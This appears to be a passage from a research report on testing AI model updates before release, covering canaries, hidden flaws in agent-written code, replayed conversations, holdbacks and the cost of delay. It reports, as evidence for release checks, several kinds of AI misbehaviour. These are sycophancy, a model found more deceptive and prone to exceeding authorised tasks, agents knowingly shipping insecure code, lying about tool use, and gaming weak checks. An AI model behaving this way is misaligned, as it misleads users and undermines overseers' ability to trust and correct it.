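Suppose an undiscovered flaw has the same chance of discovery every day, 1/τ, where τ is the mean delay in days. The chance that it stays hidden for T days is (1 − 1/τ)^T, which is very close to e^(−T/τ). The share that people discover within T days is therefore

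1 − e^(−T/τ).

When flaws take an average of one year to surface, a seven-day window reveals about 1.9% of those present at its start. Flaws introduced later in the week have less time to surface. If the agent produces them at a steady rate, people will have found only about 1% of the week's flaws by the end of the seventh day.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied more than 5,400 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, written mainly in C or C++. They estimated the time from the change that introduced each vulnerability to the change that fixed it, and the average delays were longer than a year. The table applies the formula to some of these averages.

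| Code | Mean delay | Found within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 365 days | 1.9% | 7.9% | 63% |
| Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser | 758 days | 0.9% | 3.9% | 38% |
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 1,501 days | 0.5% | 2.0% | 22% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2,602 days | 0.3% | 1.1% | 13% |

The formula predicts a median vulnerability lifetime of 1,041 days, and the observed median was 1,078. It fits these data very well up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the cases, but it fits the oldest ones poorly, partly because no flaw can be older than its project.

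The estimate for any single vulnerability has a standard error of more than 900 days, so the data can't show what happens in the first few days. Developers also catch some flaws before the next release, and many of those never enter the public catalogue, so the true share found early is probably higher than the table suggests. But the study could count only vulnerabilities that had been found and fixed, and those still hidden would lengthen the average lifetime. Even if the early share were ten times what the formula gives for the whole study, a seven-day window would miss about 95% of the flaws.

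Other measurements point to long delays. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined 3,663 vulnerabilities and found that half stayed unfixed for more than a year. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimates that vulnerabilities typically go undetected for four years, but warns that its method probably overstates the delay because it counts every earlier version that a flaw might have affected.

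Almost all of this code predates coding agents. Ordinary bugs also tend to surface faster than vulnerabilities, because users run into them without trying. But a plain error can still outlast a canary window. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, made to Intel's librealsense software. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, so the program failed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later.

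### Working code and secure code

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested models on the same kind of task since 2025. It gives each model 80 short functions to complete in four programming languages. The model can complete each one safely or unsafely, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode's scanner checks each result for one of four kinds of flaw. *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that the share of answers with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023, while the share that passes the security check has stayed between 45% and 55%. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which Veracode published in July, gives an average pass rate of 56%.

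Some of OpenAI's reasoning models did better. Veracode (2025) measured 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and the best model in the July 2026 report, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. With 80 tasks and one attempt at each, a score has a standard error of about five points, so the four-point difference is too small to establish whether the newer model is less secure.

Veracode has a commercial interest in the problem and tests models without the tools and review that surround a coding agent. Wu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on complete agents. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program. The instructions described only what the code should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

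The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. At least two-thirds of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) similarly found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks.

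These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured difficult ones. Several of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One Qwen model was in the test and helped write its materials, though it ranked in the middle.

These results show that models can get much better at writing code that compiles and works without getting much better at security. They don't show that newer models write less secure code than older ones, but an updated model's code could pass more tests and still be less secure.

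### What studies of code in use can detect

Studies of real projects follow code for longer than a canary does. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It measured how each project changed after adoption and subtracted the change in the comparison group over the same months.

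In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) rose by 30% on average, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. A test that ran for only the first few weeks would have recorded mostly the gain in speed.

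Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code, but code complexity was still about 9% higher after allowing for size. Warnings can also be false alarms. Because projects could choose among models from several companies, the results show the effect of adopting a tool but provide little evidence about any particular model update.

Liu and colleagues identified about 300,000 changes that AI assistants made to more than 6,000 public projects and ran static analysis on the code before and after each one. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced at least one issue. Of the issues they tracked over time, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. About 89% of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. The 22.7% also includes both old issues and recent ones that developers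 had had little time to fix.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Hao He, examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging) by 802 developers at one company that makes software for other businesses, between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

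The usual warning signs barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially unchanged, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored pull request, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

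That is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since people quickly undo a change that breaks the product, but it is very weak evidence about latent flaws. Suppose developers normally revert 2% of changes within 14 days, and an update raises the share of changes with a hidden flaw from 1% to 2%. If hidden flaws take a year to find on average, people find about 3.8% of the extra flaws within 14 days. Even if they reverted every faulty change they found, the revert rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.04%. Detecting that rise would take about 2.2 million changes per version, 11 times as many as the company's developers submitted in the whole study.

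Developers also often repair an old flaw with a new change instead of reverting the original change, because later code depends on it. In the company's data, bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or older faults. They say that counting reverts and quick fixes doesn't capture defects, incidents or maintenance costs, and they don't rule out a loss of quality.

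Harm can grow even if the flaw rate stays constant. If 1% of changes still contain a hidden flaw but developers merge twice as many changes, they add twice as many flaws.

### Rolling back the model leaves its code in place

After OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, new conversations used an older model, but programs written with a coding model's help keep running after the developer withdraws that model.

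Suppose users of a coding tool merge 100,000 generated changes a day, and an update raises the share with a hidden flaw from 1% to 2%. After full release, the update adds 1,000 flaws a day, or about 180,000 if the developer discovers the problem and rolls back after 180 days. If flaws take a year to find on average, people will have found about 21% of the added flaws by then, leaving about 142,000 in use. Half of those will still be undiscovered more than eight months after the rollback.

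To warn the affected customers, the developer would need to know which code came from the faulty version. Each change would need an attached record of the model version, the system prompt and settings such as reasoning effort. That record has to stay with the code when people edit it, combine several changes or copy a function into another project. The developer also needs to hear about flaws that customers find in private code. To compare versions, it needs to know how many changes each one produced, since a popular version can have more flaws than a little-used one even if it is safer.

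Current records fall well short of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects from 224 organisations active in AI, and by the end of its study period found traces of AI use in only 17% of pull requests. Liu and colleagues relied on similar traces, such as an assistant's name in the list of authors, so they missed any AI use that left none. Neither study led by He had data on which model each developer used. In the company study, the researchers tried to use release dates to estimate how three new Claude models affected output, but an invented release in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

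Linking a flaw to the change that introduced it is also hard. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested an established automatic method on cases with known answers, and it identified the right change only about 40% of the time.

With good records, a canary could still provide useful evidence long after it ended. On the tenfold schedule, the imaginary tool's canary group would merge 11,100 changes in the first three days. About 111 of them would contain a hidden flaw at the old rate, and about 222 at the new rate. People would find fewer than one of these flaws before full release. A year later they would have found about 70 at the old rate or 140 at the new one, which is easily enough to tell the two rates apart, but everyone would have been using the worse version for that year.

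### Turning hidden flaws into an immediate metric

Developers can look for flaws as soon as the model writes the code, by running security scanners and stronger tests or having another model review it. If a scanner caught half the flaws in the imaginary tool's code and raised no false alarms, the update would raise the share of flagged changes from 0.5% to 1%. A canary could detect that increase with about 2,000 changes, which the tool would reach early on the third day. Tests like those by Wu and colleagues can also compare two versions before any user gets the new one. With 450 tasks, they could reliably detect a fall of about eight percentage points in the share of secure solutions. The fall would have to be somewhat larger if an agent tends to pass or fail all three tasks built from the same vulnerability.

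Newer models may be particularly good at reviewing code. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the latest models as extraordinarily capable at finding vulnerabilities, after the company began testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and was a launch partner in Anthropic's programme for the model, so it isn't neutral. If it is right, flaws in today's code may be found sooner than the long delays in older software suggest.

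Earlier improvements in automatic testing are a reason for caution. Around 2016, open-source developers widely adopted new fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. One of them has since led to more than 3,000 fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Fuzzers are best at finding memory vulnerabilities, yet Alexopoulos and colleagues found no noticeable fall in the age of the catalogued ones that Linux developers fixed. New fuzzing techniques kept finding old flaws in parts of Linux that were already heavily tested. The catalogue omits many of the bugs that fuzzers catch early, so the study may understate how much they help.

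Static scanners can miss flaws because they look for patterns in code without running it. Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests in an existing collection also only inspected the code's text, so a program could sometimes pass if it contained certain comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. Training a model to satisfy a weak check could reduce the number of warnings without removing the flaws.

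Some flaws depend on a rule that appears nowhere in the code, such as which employees may open a customer's file. Wu and colleagues report that agents almost never wrote secure code when the weakness depended on an unstated policy like this. A scanner can't flag a violation unless it is given the rule.

Better instructions to the agent help with some flaws but not others. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) tested a prompt that asked for production-ready code. With this prompt, flaws caused by hidden security rules fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, but flaws caused by insecure instructions rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. In 90 of the 434 runs that produced a vulnerability, the agent noted the risk in its log but delivered the insecure code anyway.

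Human review could catch some of what automatic checks miss, but people are reviewing a smaller share of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

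Other evidence on review is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents attracted more comments. At the company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Merge speed is a poor guide to hidden flaws, because faster merging could mean that the code is better or that reviewers check it less carefully.

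An automated reviewer can also find only the flaws that models available at the time can detect. Opus 4.6, for example, missed the Claude Code caching bug, so a developer who relied on it to review code during a canary would have let the change through.

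## Replayed conversations, expert testers, longer windows and what they cost

Scanning generated code before release can catch a harm that a canary would miss. Developers can also test a new version on old conversations, let experienced testers overrule the metrics, or extend the canary window. Each remedy addresses only some of a canary's weaknesses, and the slower ones delay good updates as well as bad ones.

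### Replaying logged conversations

In a replay, the new version answers messages that users have already sent to the old one. Williams and colleagues used replays to produce the OpenAI forecasts described earlier.

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
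3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Another model grades each reply for 20 known kinds, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
6. After release, they grade real conversations in the same way and check the forecast.

Replay helps with counting because it exposes no users to the update, so a developer can run as many conversations as it can afford. OpenAI's audit covered about 700,000 replies, 70 times as many conversations as the imaginary service's canary handles on its first day. Replay also helps with measurement because a grader applies a written standard, so flattering the user doesn't raise an answer's score. Both versions can answer the same messages, which keeps the baseline fixed and lets the developer use paired tests.

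The forecasts predict the direction of large changes well. Replay and OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that earlier models had answered badly, both covered 13 behaviours that changed in real use by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the usual test did so in seven.

Exact rates are harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. A predicted rise of 50% is therefore no larger than the typical error.

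The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its record in real use. Any gap had to come from the replay software, which differed from the software that serves the public. Without that gap, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They have since addressed the software difference they suspect caused most of the gap. But a replay that runs on separate software can't reveal a fault in the public servers, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests.

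Replay also doesn't show how the user would answer the new reply. Suppose a delusion takes hold only after three agreeable replies in a row, and an update raises the chance of an agreeable reply from 30% to 40%. If the replies are independent, the share of conversations with three in a row rises from 2.7% to 6.4%. In a replay, the old version wrote the first two replies, so the share rises only to 3.6%. The developer would expect a third more cases when the number would actually more than double. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiment was preliminary and covered the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

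Privacy rules restrict the sample too. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use temporary chats for something embarrassing or painful, so the logs could under-represent the conversations where a bad answer matters most.

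An unreleased model that repeats a real agent task could delete real files. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge shown a real and an imitated session mistook the imitated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool responses, that share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

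*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) applies a similar approach to customer-service agents. It reports that 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. Tool calls that would have changed something if real returned invented responses, so the simulation couldn't test what happens in the company's own systems.

Outsiders can replay public logs, though less accurately. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a set of conversations people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, but errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy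 work that agents now do.

### Searching for differences nobody predicted

A grader counts only behaviours that somebody has defined, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes a way to look for differences without specifying them in advance.

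Both versions answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by subject. They set aside some prompts in each group. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and writes one sentence on how the versions differ. A second model receives that sentence and an unlabelled answer to one of the prompts that were set aside, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each version. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance.

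Anyone who reads 20 pairs of answers will find some pattern that looks convincing in those pairs, but a chance pattern should disappear in new answers to the reserved prompts. The researchers also correct for the number of descriptions they test, so that on average no more than about one in 20 of the descriptions that pass should be false.

They first tested the method on differences they had planted. For each of 36 personality traits, they instructed one copy of a Google model to adopt the trait. In every run, the method described the planted trait from at least one group of prompts unrelated to it. They then applied the method to three real changes to small open models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

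| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 groups) | Prompts that test for stereotypes (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edits to stored facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits show why such a search is useful. They were meant to change a few facts, including one about Albania's capital. Afterwards the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union and was more willing to justify harm. A standard test that scores only the model's first word, "Yes" or "No", had shown almost no change.

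Each description cost about $0.09, or roughly $18 for all 200 groups. Commercial models with longer answers would cost more, but probably far less than the agent tests described earlier.

A description that passes shows that the versions differ, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is bad. After an update meant to shorten answers, the list would probably begin with shorter answers. The method also depends on the choice of prompts. The model trained to forget Harry Potter seemed unchanged on questions about values, but gave vaguer and less accurate answers when asked to complete sentences about real people and things. Pope and colleagues warn that the method can miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. It might have found GPT-4o's flattery, which was common, but it would be a poor way to look for a dangerous reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

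### Fixed suites of behavioural tests

Once developers know about a fault, they can test every later version for it. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an update has made a model less consistent. The tool alters each input in a way that should affect the answer predictably. For example, an extra space or a typing error should leave the answer unchanged, and an added "not" should often reverse it. Using only inputs that both versions originally answered correctly, the tool compares how often each version responds properly to the altered copy.

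The tool found 16 regressions in a trial of three successive updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under its rules. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that held up when an extra space was added fell from 69% to 45%, a regression that a team looking only at accuracy would have missed.

Hossain and colleagues tested older, smaller models that sort text into categories and give the same answer each time. A chat model's answers vary between runs, so its developer would need repeated answers and a statistical test, but the principle still applies. To test for sycophancy, a developer could ask whether a business plan is sound, ask again adding that the user is proud of it, and check that the assessment stays the same.

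The tool compares each version only with the last one that passed, so small losses could build up unless the developer also tests against a frozen reference. A test suite can also miss regressions that its tests don't cover, however long engineers spend on it, as Anthropic found with its length limit for Claude Code.

### Testers who can stop a release

Expert testers can notice a fault that no metric covers, as members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team did in April 2025. The next month, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

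There is little public evidence about whether OpenAI has kept that promise. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company shelved the model after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Those were test results, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers objected but the metrics were good. OpenAI may also have stopped other launches on testers' advice without outsiders hearing about it.

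A veto would also block some good updates, because testers are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a fault that the metrics miss, and testers object to seven of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. Only 28% of their objections would be justified. If every objection blocked an update, the company would lose 18 good updates to stop seven bad ones. It would do better to let an objection pause the release while engineers build a test for the specific complaint. In April 2025 that might have meant counting how often the new version praised weak ideas. An automated search for differences between versions could help testers turn vague unease into something engineers can measure.

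Expert testers can't fix the other weaknesses of a canary. If a team reads 300 conversations and finds no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be one in 100. The testers also won't become emotionally dependent on the model during a few days of testing.

OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers would try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers are a poor guide to what the average user thinks, but they may be good at spotting faults. An alpha group could let people like the "power users" who flagged the flattery in 2025 report problems directly to the engineers. But it would probably include few of the people most at risk from a flattering model, and those people might not see anything to report.

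### Soak periods and holdbacks

A soak period gives problems that develop slowly time to appear while most people still have the old version. It suits faults like Claude Code's caching bug, which affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. Such sessions would have been scarce in the first hours of a canary. Anthropic announced soak periods after that episode, but didn't specify in its April 2026 account how long they last or which results would end one early.

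In a holdback, almost everyone receives the new version while a small random group stays on the old one for weeks or months. The developer can compare the two versions over the same period without delaying the update. But if the update is harmful, nearly everyone is exposed to it while the evidence accumulates.

The holdback group can be small. On a service with a billion weekly users, 0.1% is a million people. If 2% of them answered a survey at the start and the end, the developer would have 20,000 pairs of answers. Under the assumptions used earlier for trials of emotional dependence, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, smaller than any effect those trials found. The developer should count everyone it assigned, including those who have stopped using the product. Otherwise a version that drives unhappy people away would seem to have made its users happier.

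Time is the harder constraint. Williams and colleagues drew on four major models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, a three-month holdback would often end after the next model had arrived. It would also measure the combined effect of every update in between, so a team could learn that the product had become worse without knowing which update was responsible.

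A long soak period creates a queue. If each update soaks for four weeks and a new one is ready every eight days, the pace at OpenAI in early 2026, three more will be waiting when the first reaches everyone. The team can run several canaries at once, but their signals will be harder to separate. It can combine the waiting updates into one, but a fault will be harder to trace. Or it can release less often.

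Holdbacks also cost money, because the developer has to keep the old model running, along with its old serving code if it wants a clean comparison. They raise ethical questions too, because urgent safety fixes have to reach the holdback group, and if the new version proves clearly safer, the developer has no good reason to leave people on the old one.

### Early signs of late effects

Companies that run online experiments face the same difficulty with outcomes such as whether a customer stays for a year. One answer is a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. The developer uses past records to learn how first-week behaviour relates to what happened months later. In a new A/B test, it measures first-week behaviour in both groups and uses that relationship to predict the long-term difference between them.

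The prediction is right only if the update affects the later outcome entirely through the early measurement. If S is the early measurement and Y the later outcome, the true long-term effect is

ΔY = β·ΔS + γ,

where β is the effect of a change in S on Y, and γ is the part of the update's effect that bypasses S. The surrogate estimates only β·ΔS.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how γ can matter. The sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social contacts but not the time they spent on them. A surrogate that predicted later loneliness from time with friends would have given an estimated effect of zero, however the chatbot had affected the quality of people's friendships.

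The old relationship can also mislead if, for example, loneliness leads people to use chatbots more rather than the reverse. And a new model can change what a measurement means. If an update made the model more flattering, a return visit could change from a good sign to a bad one.

Judging by the trials described earlier, a first-week survey could catch a growing inclination to confide in a chatbot but would miss most of the rise in separation distress. A developer can learn which early measures to trust only by running some long trials. It could keep long holdbacks for a few major releases, check which first-week measures predicted the long-term results, and use those measures on the updates in between.

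### What a delay costs

Waiting also keeps good updates from people. Suppose a share q of updates contains a fault that a longer window would catch. Such a fault does h units of harm a day and would otherwise stay in service for L days. A good update does g units of good a day, and the longer window delays it by D days. Waiting is worthwhile if

q·h·L > (1 − q)·g·D.

The table assumes that 5% of updates have such a fault. It shows how many times larger a bad update's daily harm must be than a good update's daily benefit for waiting to be worthwhile.

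| How long the fault would otherwise last | One-week wait | Four-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days, about as long as the flattering GPT-4o update | 33 | 133 |
| 6 weeks, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests | 3.2 | 13 |
| 180 days, as in the example of hidden code flaws | 0.7 | 3.0 |

A long wait is rarely worthwhile if the public will expose a fault within days. It is most valuable for faults that would otherwise go unnoticed for months, but a longer window is least likely to catch them, since even a month reveals few hidden code flaws. The last row therefore applies only if the developer uses the wait for something that can find the fault, such as a security scan of the code.

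The formula also puts harm and benefit on one scale, but a developer may reasonably refuse to trade off a risk of suicide against slightly better answers. Delay can also reduce safety. A month-long soak period for OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 would have delayed its far better answers in difficult mental health conversations for most people.

Even an ordinary canary can do more harm than good. In simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction. Their models had to keep up with changing data, so holding a new version in a canary probably meant that more predictions came from an outdated one. The result is weak evidence about chatbots, since an old chatbot loses value more slowly and a bad answer can do far more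 damage than one misclassified row of data. But developers can estimate the harm a canary does by delaying an update.

### Why the published cases give no miss rate

A developer can't judge how much any of these remedies is worth without knowing how often its present process fails. The published cases can't provide that rate, because they include only the regressions that got through, that somebody noticed and that a company chose to explain. The table shows how different the full record could be for a company that publishes three cases in a year.

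| Regressions the process stopped | Reached everyone and published | Reached everyone and never published | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 85% |

The published cases also over-represent faults that people can see. Users noticed stray Chinese characters, a forgetful coding tool and absurd flattery. They would find it harder to notice that a model introduces slightly more security flaws or makes a few people slightly more isolated. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that explains its failures will appear to have more of them than one that stays silent.

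A developer could measure how often its release checks miss regressions by planting faults, as Pope and colleagues did with personality traits. It could make a model slightly more flattering or slightly worse at arithmetic, run it through the checks without telling the people who run them, and record whether they flag it. This harms nobody in offline tests and replays, but in a live canary it would mean deliberately giving some users a worse product. A fault that takes months to do damage would have to stay in place for months.
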